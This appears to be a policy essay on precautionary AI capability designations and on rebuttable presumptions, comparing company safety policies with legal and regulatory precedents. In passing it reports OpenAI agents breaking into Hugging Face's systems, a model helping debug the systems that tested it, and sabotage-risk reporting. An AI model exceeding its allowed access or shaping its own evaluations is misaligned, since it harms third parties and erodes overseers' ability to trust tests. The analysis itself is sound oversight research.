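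- map the most likely and most serious ways in which the model could contribute to a catastrophe;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that researchers with realistic resources could not draw those skills out, even from versions without safety training;
- forecast informally whether further work would improve the results before the next assessment.

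If Anthropic could not make this case, it would "act as though" the model had crossed the threshold. It would upgrade its safeguards and check that the model did not also need the next level up. The test was whether a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold, but the policy gave no number for this, so it could mean a probability of 30 percent or 3 percent. Then as now, Anthropic judged for itself whether its case was good enough. It also warned in a footnote of a possible "substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but Anthropic still could not rule out the risk. It expected to apply safeguards that would sometimes prove unnecessary.

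Anthropic first did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against the theft of model weights and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and use them. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, but could not rule it out because the model performed clearly better than its predecessor. Some of the outside experts who probed the model also reported that it performed in a qualitatively different way from any they had tested before.

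The protections included classifiers, separate models that monitor requests and answers and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls in place, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. It acknowledged that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate requests, and said it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It had decided to apply them before it finished testing, partly to practise before they became necessary. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gave the model's "demonstrated capabilities" as the reason for the same protections.

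OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. It treated the product as High for biology and chemistry, the level at which a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was taking a precaution. In June, it had set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing because its models were approaching that level, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

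In that 2026 post, OpenAI announced a precaution at a higher level. It said on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, was Critical for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It isolated testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored all the model's work as an agent and paused internal activities that did not meet the new requirements.

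By August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical level. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed it did. In the meantime, Astra had scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws discovered more recently. While taking that test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also turned unknown flaws in a hardened browser into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file.

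This is the best case so far for acting on doubt. Waiting for OpenAI's positive finding would have delayed the controls by 25 days, and Astra might have been attacking test targets under weaker isolation in the meantime. But the example is limited because OpenAI made both judgments itself. The precaution also wasn't the only cause of the delay to Astra's training, some of which came from OpenAI's response to a separate incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Doubt about cyber capability is also easier to settle than doubt about research automation, because an expert can watch an attack succeed, while no single demonstration would show that AI had doubled the pace of a company's research.

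### Were the biology designations false alarms?

A laboratory trial offers a partial check on the two biology designations. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 novices who were randomly assigned to use either language models or only the internet for tasks that together model the process of producing a virus in a laboratory. In the language model group, 5.2 percent completed the whole process, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, and they used independent adjudicators. Earlier hands-on trials were rare and either very short or limited to ten participants at most.

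On this evidence, the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists, which suggests that the safeguards may not have been needed. But in groups this size, 5.2 and 6.6 percent are only about four and five people. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial doesn't rule out that the models nearly tripled the chance of success, or that they cut it by three quarters. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' pooled estimate was that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. These results offer little reassurance to anyone who thinks that a modest increase in the number of capable people is dangerous.

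The trial also measured something different from the thresholds, because it tested how ordinary volunteers performed over one summer. A small group determined to build a weapon might keep trying for years, and the average volunteer's performance reveals little about what the most capable or persistent one could do.

Even a much larger trial that found no effect would not show that the developers were wrong to act, because they claimed only that they could not rule out a crossing. A precaution taken on a 10 percent chance will usually turn out to have been unnecessary, but it can still have been right if missing a real crossing would do enough harm. An observer could check whether a precautionary rule is well calibrated only by comparing, across many designations, how often the models proved to be over the threshold with the probabilities the developers gave at the time. Neither Anthropic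 nor OpenAI gave a probability with its biology designation.

### Ruling out the automation of AI research

Anthropic's earlier policy applied the same rule to AI research. In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It would reach the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate progress. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic would need ASL-3 security and a written case that it had contained the risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

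For a while, ruling out both levels was easy. Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not yet do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Failing such a test is strong evidence that a model is below the threshold, because a model that can't do these tasks can't do a researcher's whole job. Once a model passes, the test is no longer useful for ruling out a crossing, and it is only weak evidence of one, because a researcher also has to plan for weeks, work with colleagues and decide what is worth doing.

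With Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's tests were close to that point. Anthropic had been confident that any model scoring below 0.6 on one set of research tasks was short of AI R&D-4, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. The model also sped up a test program 252-fold, above the threshold of 100-fold. But it solved 21 of 45 difficult programming problems, just under Anthropic's limit of half, and fell short when asked to build a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language.

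Anthropic therefore relied partly on a survey of 18 employees, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool. None thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher, although two described it as a near-complete replacement, with caveats. Anthropic had decided that the survey would count towards ruling out a crossing if fewer than half of the respondents thought the model could do the whole job and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. Eight of the 18 could thus have said that the model had crossed the threshold without changing the result. On its own, that rule is too weak for a standard that requires 95 percent confidence that there was no crossing.

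When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence. On the task of speeding up a program, the model reached a 427-fold improvement with experimental software, more than twice its result with the standard software. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need 40 hours to reach a 300-fold improvement. The gap between the model's two results suggests that the standard tests had missed some of its ability, which is a serious problem for a developer who has to show that nobody can get more out of the model.

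METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this time Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model was more than 50 percent likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. It found that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as none out of 16.

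The follow-up was reasonable, but Anthropic mentions no similar check on the eleven who had said no. If some of them had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out, so the procedure could only move the count toward no. The wording of the question is a bigger problem. Someone who thought the chance was 40 percent should have answered no, so all 16 could have believed that and the result would still have been unanimous. A 40 percent chance is far too high for any cautious certifier to rule out a crossing. Asking each person for a probability would have avoided this.

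Anthropic acknowledged the weakness of its case, calling it "more tenuous than for any previous model". It placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" and expected with high probability that models in the near future could cross the threshold. It also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the systems that tested it. Anthropic didn't think this created a significant risk, partly because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. But a developer who needs to show that a model lacks an ability depends heavily on tests that the model has not influenced.

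Read strictly, Anthropic's policy required it to act as though Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4 if it could not show otherwise. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed, but still did nearly everything a crossing would have required. Opus 4.6 was already under ASL-3 security, and Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. When it made that promise, Anthropic said this would let it comply with its policy without difficult calls about edge cases. The extra duty was essentially to write a report, so a false alarm would have meant little extra work and a low cutoff was easy to justify. The drawback is that the official finding stayed at "does not cross", so the public got the precaution but no estimate of how likely a crossing was. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed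 with the decision to release the model but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to be reliably right for Opus 5.

### Does the rule fire for every strong model?

Critics object that no one can prove a negative, so every sufficiently strong model ends up counting as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic's experience with AI research partly supports this objection. When the last useful test stops working, the developer can no longer clear a model, however far it is from automating research. In practice, the "cannot rule it out" rule then replaces the written threshold with a lower one set by how hard the available tests are. Two companies with equally capable models could get different results because one had built a harder test.

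People often prove negatives to a stated level of confidence. Drug regulators accept trials that show, within a set margin, that a new drug is no worse than an old one. AI developers have also cleared strong models. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 at its ordinary level of protection because, unlike Opus 4, the model did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic also ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections for Opus 4. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical, for cybersecurity a month before it found that it could not clear Astra. In each of these cases, the company could still find a gap between the model and the threshold. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up spans a wide range, but a certifier who trusted it could still rule out a fivefold speed-up.

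Publishing a probability would answer more of the objection, because "cannot rule it out" can cover both a remote possibility and a near certainty. If a company designates three models in a row and gives probabilities of 10, 25 and 60 percent, a security team can see which one deserves most attention, even though all three carry the same label. The probabilities would depend on judgment, and people inside the company might skew them. Over time, outsiders could check a developer's probabilities for cyber capability, because doubts like those about Astra get resolved. They could rarely check probabilities about the pace of AI research, as METR's inconclusive review of Anthropic showed.

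### Does a rule that always fires get rewritten?

Critics also worry that a company won't keep a voluntary rule that adds duties at every release. Each false alarm gives its staff another reason to call the rule unworkable, and rivals without such a rule can move faster. The timing of Anthropic's rewrite fits this worry. Two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that no longer treats a failure to rule out a crossing as a crossing. The rewrite changed much else, so the timing alone doesn't show that the rule's constant demands caused it. Anthropic said that the old policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards and that ASL-3 had proved feasible, so the rule seems to have been useful while the company could meet its requirements.

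The rule would be less burdensome if new evidence could end a designation. Anthropic left this option open for Opus 4 when it said it might remove the ASL-3 protections. If a designation instead lapsed after 90 days unless someone proved a crossing, the developer could simply wait, because doubt would then count in its favour. If only new evidence could end it, the developer would have a reason to pay for better tests, especially where the safeguards were expensive. A certifier could also use two cutoffs, such as designating a model above 10 percent and lifting the designation below 5 percent, so that small changes in the estimate did not switch the safeguards on and off.

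Letting a designation expire would help less with AI research, because new models come out quickly. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5. By the time a careful study had cleared the older model, its successor would need its own designation. The study would be more useful if it measured something that carries over from one model to the next, such as the company's overall pace of progress.

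A precaution with no expiry date can also permanently replace a finding. A year after OpenAI took its precaution with ChatGPT agent, it was still "treating" newer models as High for biology. With that wording, OpenAI can keep the safeguards in place without ever having to say whether it thinks the threshold has been crossed.

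## The case for a presumption that the developer must rebut

A rebuttable presumption requires a decision on whether a developer's models have crossed the threshold, a question that a precaution can leave open. Once the certifier has proved a basic fact that outsiders can check, such as a jump in how fast the models improve, the developer has to show that the models have not crossed the threshold. Doubt alone does not trigger the presumption, so a developer whose models show no such jump does not have to prove anything.

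### Who can produce the evidence most cheaply

A developer can often find in its own logs how much computing power each experiment used, how many researchers it hired and when its staff first used a model internally. A certifier needs this information to separate the effect of AI from the effect of new chips or new staff. METR, by contrast, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and could still give only a wide range. If the developer loses when evidence is missing, it has a reason to find that evidence.

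Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that asking companies to publish more would not be enough, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that assess themselves.

American courts sometimes put the burden on the better-informed side for similar reasons. In *Campbell v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court described it as an ordinary rule of fairness that litigants need not establish facts "peculiarly within the knowledge" of their opponents. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), however, it left the burden on parents who challenged a school district's education plan for their disabled son. The Court accepted that school districts have more information and expertise, but it ruled against the parents partly because federal law already entitled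 them to see the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation. If outsiders had a similar right to see AI developers' records, there would be less reason to shift the burden, but for now they mostly depend on the developer's consent.

### From trigger to finding

Suppose a public body tracks how fast each developer's models gain points on a published index of benchmarks, and the threshold is crossed when AI doubles the pace of progress. Under its rule, the certifier presumes a crossing if a developer's models have gained points at twice their 2024 rate for six months. The certifier has to prove the basic fact, which is the doubled rate. The presumed conclusion is that AI caused the doubling, which the index can't show because a bigger budget could also have caused it.

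The developer then has a fixed period to respond, perhaps 30 days. It can dispute the basic fact, for example by showing that the certifier tested an older model with poor tools and so exaggerated the gain. Or it can accept the basic fact and explain it differently, for example with records showing that it tripled its computing power in the same six months and experiments in which researchers without AI tools improved models almost as fast. Proof of good security would not rebut the presumption, because the threshold concerns how much AI contributes to research, and security is part of the response to a crossing.

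Some duties should apply while the certifier considers the rebuttal. Otherwise, a developer could gain time by filing a complicated rebuttal that was slow to review and that it expected to lose. Protecting model weights should be one of these duties because it is useless after a theft, while a published safety argument could wait for the finding. However, a developer with a good answer would pay for some weeks of security it didn't need.

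### Silence and missing records

If the developer doesn't respond at all, the certifier declares a crossing on the basic facts. The case is harder if the developer hands over its computing budget but withholds an internal study of how much AI sped up its researchers. The certifier may then draw an *adverse inference*, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the side that withheld it.

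Courts have for centuries presumed against a party that withholds evidence. In the English case of *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not give them back, so nobody else could value them. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should presume that the stones were of the finest quality that would fit the setting. Similarly, if a foreign company does not cooperate to the best of its ability in an American anti-dumping case, the Commerce Department may choose, from the facts it has, the ones that count against the company.

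Withholding such a study is weaker evidence of a crossing when developers have innocent reasons to withhold it. Suppose developers that have crossed a threshold would withhold the study 80 percent of the time, and developers that have not would do so 40 percent of the time to protect trade secrets. Withholding would then move a certifier from even odds to a 67 percent probability that the developer has crossed. If developers could show the study to the certifier in confidence, perhaps only 10 percent of those that had not crossed would still refuse, and a refusal would raise the probability to 89 percent.

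Records can also disappear for ordinary reasons. Under US federal civil procedure, a court may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them. A developer that routinely deleted its experiment logs every month could avoid that inference, so the certifier would need to require developers to keep the logs before any dispute arises.

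### How convincing a rebuttal must be

Lawyers disagree about what a presumption should do once the other side has offered some evidence against the presumed fact. James Bradley Thayer, a Harvard law professor, argued in 1898 that the presumption should then disappear. Edmund Morgan, a later Harvard professor, thought it should shift the burden of persuasion, so the other side loses unless it proves the presumed fact untrue.

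Federal Rule of Evidence 301 does not shift the burden of persuasion, and American federal courts mostly follow Thayer's theory of presumptions when they apply it. According to vLex's *Federal Rule 301*, the opposing party rebuts the presumption by offering evidence from which a reasonable jury could find the presumed fact untrue, even if the jury does not believe that evidence.

*Presumptions and the New Rules of Evidence in Minnesota* (Thompson, 1976) illustrates the difference with the presumption that a posted letter arrived. Under both Thayer's and Morgan's views, the court must find that the letter arrived if the opponent offers no evidence. If the opponent offers evidence that it never came, under Thayer's view the presumption disappears and the side claiming delivery has to persuade the jury without it. Under Morgan's view, the jury must still find that the letter arrived unless the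 opponent persuades them that it didn't.

The same contrast applies to the developer whose models gained points at twice their 2024 rate. The table shows what the certifier would find under each rule, depending on how likely a crossing looks after both sides have offered evidence. The Rule 301 column assumes the certifier can find a crossing only if one is more likely than not.

| Probability of a crossing after the developer responds | Rule 301 | Developer must show that "no crossing" is more likely than not | Developer must show "no crossing" with 75% confidence |
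|---|---|---|---|
| Developer offers nothing | Crossing | Crossing | Crossing |
| 20% | No crossing | No crossing | No crossing |
| 40% | No crossing | No crossing | Crossing |
| 50% | No crossing | Crossing | Crossing |
| 60% | Crossing | Crossing | Crossing |

If the standard is "more likely than not", the two views differ only when the evidence is evenly balanced. That may not be rare, since a certifier who can't decide is in much the same position, and METR's best guess for Anthropic was almost exactly the doubling that the company's threshold describes. The gap widens as the standard rises. A certifier who had to be 75 percent sure of a crossing under Rule 301 would reach a different result from the last column at every probability between 25 and 75 percent. A law that said only "the developer may rebut" would leave the choice between the two views to whoever applied it first.

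The United States Congress chose only after a long argument. After thirteen years of study and debate, as Thompson recounts, the committee that drafted the federal rules proposed Morgan's view because it thought Thayer's gave presumptions too little effect. The House of Representatives preferred a compromise in which the jury would weigh the presumption as evidence. The Senate rejected this, quoting the view that presumptions "are not evidence, but ways of dealing with evidence", and pointed out that California had repealed a similar rule after 93 troublesome years. A certifier could make the same mistake by counting an index jump as evidence of a crossing and then counting the presumption, which rests on that same jump, as further evidence.

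California's replacement rule sorts presumptions by purpose. Those that reflect what probably happened shift only the burden of producing evidence, while those that serve a social policy, such as the stability of property titles, shift the burden of persuasion. For AI thresholds, if the only problem is that the developer holds the evidence, requiring the developer to produce it is enough, provided the certifier can test it. Shifting the burden of persuasion also requires assuming that a missed crossing does more harm than a false alarm, an assumption the "cannot rule it out" rule also depends on.

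### The EU's presumption for large models

The European Union's AI Act contains a presumption that the developer must rebut, although it concerns a model's general capabilities and not AI research. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps.

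The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes that level or after the provider learns that it will. Notification in advance is practical because developers allocate computing power beforehand, according to recital 112 of the Act, which is reproduced with the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the provider fails to demonstrate this, the classification stands. The Act therefore shifts the burden of persuasion to the provider, as Morgan would have wanted, but does not specify what probability would make an argument "sufficiently substantiated".

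The European Commission explained how it would judge such arguments in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), providers must argue about what the model can do, and showing that they have mitigated its risks is not enough. The firm adds that the Commission keeps wide discretion. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* mentions two kinds of evidence a provider could use: benchmark results and scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training. The provider must meet the extra obligations throughout the review.

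A provider can't avoid the duties by saying nothing, because the Commission may designate a model that it learns about in some other way. Once the Commission designates a model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons". Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that companies never release, which would include models that a developer uses only in its own research.

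Much of this procedure would transfer to AI research, but the facts would be harder to establish. A developer can calculate its training compute before training starts and can compare its model with rivals by running benchmarks. No comparable test shows how much of a company's progress is due to AI. The Commission could therefore cite benchmark scores to reject a weak rebuttal about general capabilities, whereas a certifier might find a rebuttal about research speed-up unconvincing but have no evidence against it.

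### Mergers and the weight of a rebuttal

American merger law has used a similar presumption for more than sixty years. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), two banks planned a merger that would have given them at least 30 percent of commercial banking in the Philadelphia area. The Supreme Court held that a merger that gives a firm an undue market share and significantly increases concentration is "so inherently likely to lessen competition substantially" that courts must block it unless evidence clearly shows otherwise.

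Regulators usually measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares. A market with five firms of 20 percent each scores 5 × 20², or 2,000. If two of them merge, the score becomes 40² + 3 × 20², or 2,800. Under the federal agencies' 2023 guidelines, the presumption applies when a merger raises the score by more than 100 and results in either a score above 1,800 or a merged firm with more than 30 percent of the market. The merger in this example meets both the score and share tests. Market shares are easier to establish than the effect on future prices, which is what matters legally.

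In *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990), a federal appeals court divided the dispute into three steps. The government shows that the merger would produce undue concentration. The merging firms then produce evidence that the likely effect is smaller than the concentration figures suggest, for instance because new competitors could easily enter. If they succeed, the government must produce more evidence and persuade the court. The appeals court refused to require a "clear" showing from the firms, and the burden of persuasion stayed with the government throughout. The rule had sounded like Morgan's in 1963, but it now worked much more like Thayer's.

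The *Baker Hughes* court also required more rebuttal evidence when the government's initial case was stronger. A certifier could do the same for AI research, accepting a short explanation from a developer whose pace is 2.1 times its baseline and expecting detailed experiments from one at four times. In *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court let a coal merger stand because one of the companies had already committed most of its reserves to long-term contracts, so its past sales overstated how well it could compete. A developer could similarly argue that a jump in its pace came from a discovery that its researchers made without AI and can't repeat.

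### Chemicals and who has to supply the data

The American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left both the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion largely with the regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without proof of safety. To restrict one, the EPA had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome effective rule. To order a company to test a chemical, it first had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people were exposed, so it often needed data before it could require companies to produce more. By 2005, it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and restricted five. The EPA worked for ten years on its 1989 ban on most uses of asbestos, and a court struck down most of the ban in 1991. In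 2016, Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests and restrict chemicals.

The EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, makes companies supply the data, under the slogan "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety information, and larger tonnages require more information. Companies also bear the burden of persuasion for certain substances of very high concern. They must stop using these by a set date unless they obtain an authorisation. To get one, they must show either that they adequately control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists. To restrict other substances, European authorities must still show that the risk is unacceptable.

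REACH's system is an attractive model for AI research because it makes every company produce some data and reserves the heavier burden for the most worrying cases. But requiring companies to submit data doesn't guarantee that the data are good. A German government institute reported in 2018 that roughly a third of the registrations it had examined for high-volume chemicals did not meet the data requirements. The companies had kept selling these chemicals by submitting files that nobody had yet checked thoroughly.

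### Choosing a trigger: the pace of progress

The fact that triggers a presumption must make the presumed conclusion more likely. In 1910, the US Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi law that required a railway to produce some evidence when one of its trains injured somebody. In 1929, it rejected a Georgia rule that presumed a railway negligent after a collision at a level crossing and made the railway prove otherwise, since a collision alone is little evidence of who was careless. A trigger such as a developer's revenue would have a similar defect. Outsiders should also be able to agree on whether the trigger has occurred. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes a British government recommendation that thresholds be specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree".

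*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that could serve as a trigger, though they intend it as a common minimum threshold for all companies. A company would cross the threshold when a model causes AI progress to run at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. To measure this, they divide the points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index between two of the company's leading models by the time between their releases, then compare the result with the company's rate in a fixed earlier period. The period has to be fixed because a company that kept accelerating would otherwise keep raising its own baseline.

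The figure comes from the companies' own policies. Doubling the pace of progress for a year, as in Anthropic's threshold, adds twelve months of progress beyond the baseline. OpenAI's fivefold pace adds four extra months every month, so it reaches the same twelve in three months. This assumes that OpenAI's "several months" means three and that the two companies use the same baseline.

Anterola and colleagues tried the test on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026. It scored 161, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's models had gained 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer rate is 2.66 times the older one, well short of five times.

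The test would miss a lot if its result were final. A company that progressed at four times its baseline for a year would gain 36 extra months of progress without triggering it. That is three times the total that the proposal attributes to either company's threshold. A presumption could use a lower figure, such as twice the baseline, because the developer has a chance to explain the result. Mythos Preview would have triggered that presumption, and Anthropic would have had to show how much of the jump came from something other than AI.

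A lower figure makes errors in the scores more important. If each of the four scores behind the Mythos calculation were off by one point, the ratio could be as low as 2.1 or as high as 3.4. Suppose a company's true pace is 1.5 times its baseline and the typical error in the measured ratio is 0.3. A single reading would then exceed two about 5 percent of the time, and at least one of four independent readings in a year would do so about 18 percent of the time. Even with accurate measurements, a company could trigger the test simply by buying many more chips. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for a jump in training or experimental compute, and a developer could include that evidence in its rebuttal. They also argue that faster progress may justify extra safety measures whatever its cause, because it brings other dangers closer.

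The easiest way to cheat is to delay a release. If Anthropic had waited another 134 days to announce Mythos Preview, the ratio would have halved to 1.33. The date a model first became available inside the company would be a better measure, but companies don't always publish it, so the proposal suggests outside audits. Anthropic also chose its own mix of benchmarks for the index, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. One outside body would have to calculate every company's score. Even then, the trigger would be late, because a jump in a new model's score reflects how the company worked before that model existed.

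### Choosing a trigger: task length and AI's share of research

Another proposal would have OpenAI halt when an independent body determines that METR's 50 percent time horizon has reached two months. This horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to produce a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts, although the choice is somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement, so an independent judgement would be a change.

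The proposal would need to specify whether "two months" means working time or calendar time. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, while two calendar months contain about 1,460. If horizons double every three and a half months, as the proposal assumes, the 350-hour threshold would be crossed about seven months earlier. METR measures working time, so 350 hours is the natural reading.

A task-length trigger has the advantage of measuring what a model can do before a company's overall pace has changed. But nobody can currently measure a two-month horizon. Anterola and colleagues judged in 2026 that METR's measure was close to its ceiling because it included few tasks that the leading models could not complete. An evaluator would need many tasks that take a person weeks and would have to pay people to do them for comparison. A developer could also lower the measured horizon by giving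 the evaluator a version of the model with weaker tools or a smaller computing budget.

This trigger could be wrong in both directions. METR's tasks have clear criteria for success and much research doesn't, so a model might pass the line and still be poor at choosing what to study. Or a company running thousands of agents on day-long tasks might double its research pace with a horizon far below two months. Random error matters less here than it does for a measure of pace, because horizons have tended to rise from one generation to the next. Once one model crosses the line, correctly or by mistake, nearly every later model would cross it too. A trigger that stays on would be a poor way to decide when to halt, since the halt might never end, but it is acceptable for a presumption if a developer that rebuts it once can rely on the same evidence for similar models.

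A third option is to count the share of research that AI leads, and a simple calculation can help show where to set the threshold. If a project's steps happen in sequence and AI does a fraction *s* of the original work instantly, the project goes at most 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast. A share of 25 percent allows a speed-up of 1.33 times, and doubling the speed requires a share of at least 50 percent. This leaves out any improvement in the quality of ideas, which could make research more productive at a lower share.

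However, AI adds work as well as taking over work that people already did. At OpenAI's logged rate of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, agents account for about 76 percent of the combined total. Under the formula, that share would allow about a fourfold speed-up. But if agents mostly run extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, the true speed-up could be close to none. A trigger at 50 percent would therefore raise many false alarms unless the certifier counted only the kinds of work that people did before.

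The share is also the easiest of these measures to manipulate. A developer decides what counts as leading a project, and it could classify work as human-led whenever a researcher approved the agent's plan. A company that wanted to impress investors could instead overstate how much work its agents led. An outside body could reduce this problem by classifying a random sample of projects itself, but it would need to read confidential research.

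A certifier could require two of the three triggers before presuming a crossing. If each trigger misfired 10 percent of the time and the errors were independent, at least one would misfire 27 percent of the time and at least two only about 3 percent of the time. The actual reduction would be smaller because the errors have common causes. For example, heavy training on benchmark-style tasks could inflate both a model's index score and its time horizon.

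### When a trigger goes stale

Critics can argue that the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations becomes a worse proxy over time. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025, and as chips become cheaper, many models above it will be well behind the best. The threshold could also exclude models as capable as some it covers. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a baseline year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using a ninth as many, and stay below the threshold.

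Article 51 requires the Commission to change the figure when technological developments make this necessary. American regulators have similarly revised their merger presumption, raising the concentration score that triggers it from 1,800 to 2,500 in 2010 and returning it to 1,800 in 2023. Those revisions came more than a decade apart, but AI benchmarks can become useless in months. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those assumptions fail. A trigger could carry similar conditions, for example that the best models still fail at least a third of the benchmark's tasks.

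Once a trigger expires, the certifier has no basic fact to prove until a replacement is ready. One answer is to keep the old trigger in place until then. This would produce more false alarms for a while, but developers could rebut them. It would not help with crossings that the old trigger missed.

### When rebuttal becomes routine

If every new model triggers the presumption, developers will learn to file a standard rebuttal with every release. Under Rule 301's standard, a report by one credible expert might rebut the presumption each time. The certifier would then have to prove a crossing without the presumption, though it would have the developer's report. A Morgan-style presumption demands more of developers, but only if the certifier has enough staff to read what they submit, as the faulty REACH registrations show.

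The certifier could track the share of rebuttals it accepts. If it accepted 19 out of 20, either the trigger would be too sensitive or the review too lax, and an outside check of a few accepted rebuttals could show which. Brundage and colleagues recognise that audits could become a checkbox exercise, and they want auditors to define their own measures instead of just validating the ones a company picks. They also want rules that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and audit firms. The same rules would make sense for experts who prepare rebuttals.

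Some rebuttals should become routine. A company that had shown that its faster progress came from a new data centre could reasonably cite that finding when it released a slightly improved model three weeks later. The certifier would need new evidence once the company changed how its researchers used AI, or once the extra computing power no longer explained the gains.

### Trade secrets

A convincing rebuttal may reveal how a company trains its models. Competitors, and perhaps foreign intelligence services, would like to know how much computing power a developer uses for experiments and which methods gave the largest gains. Developers could reasonably rather be wrongly found to have crossed a threshold than publish this information, which would make the presumption a poor test of whether they had crossed it.

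The usual solution is to keep the evidence confidential and publish the conclusion. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while respecting trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict nondisclosure agreements. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

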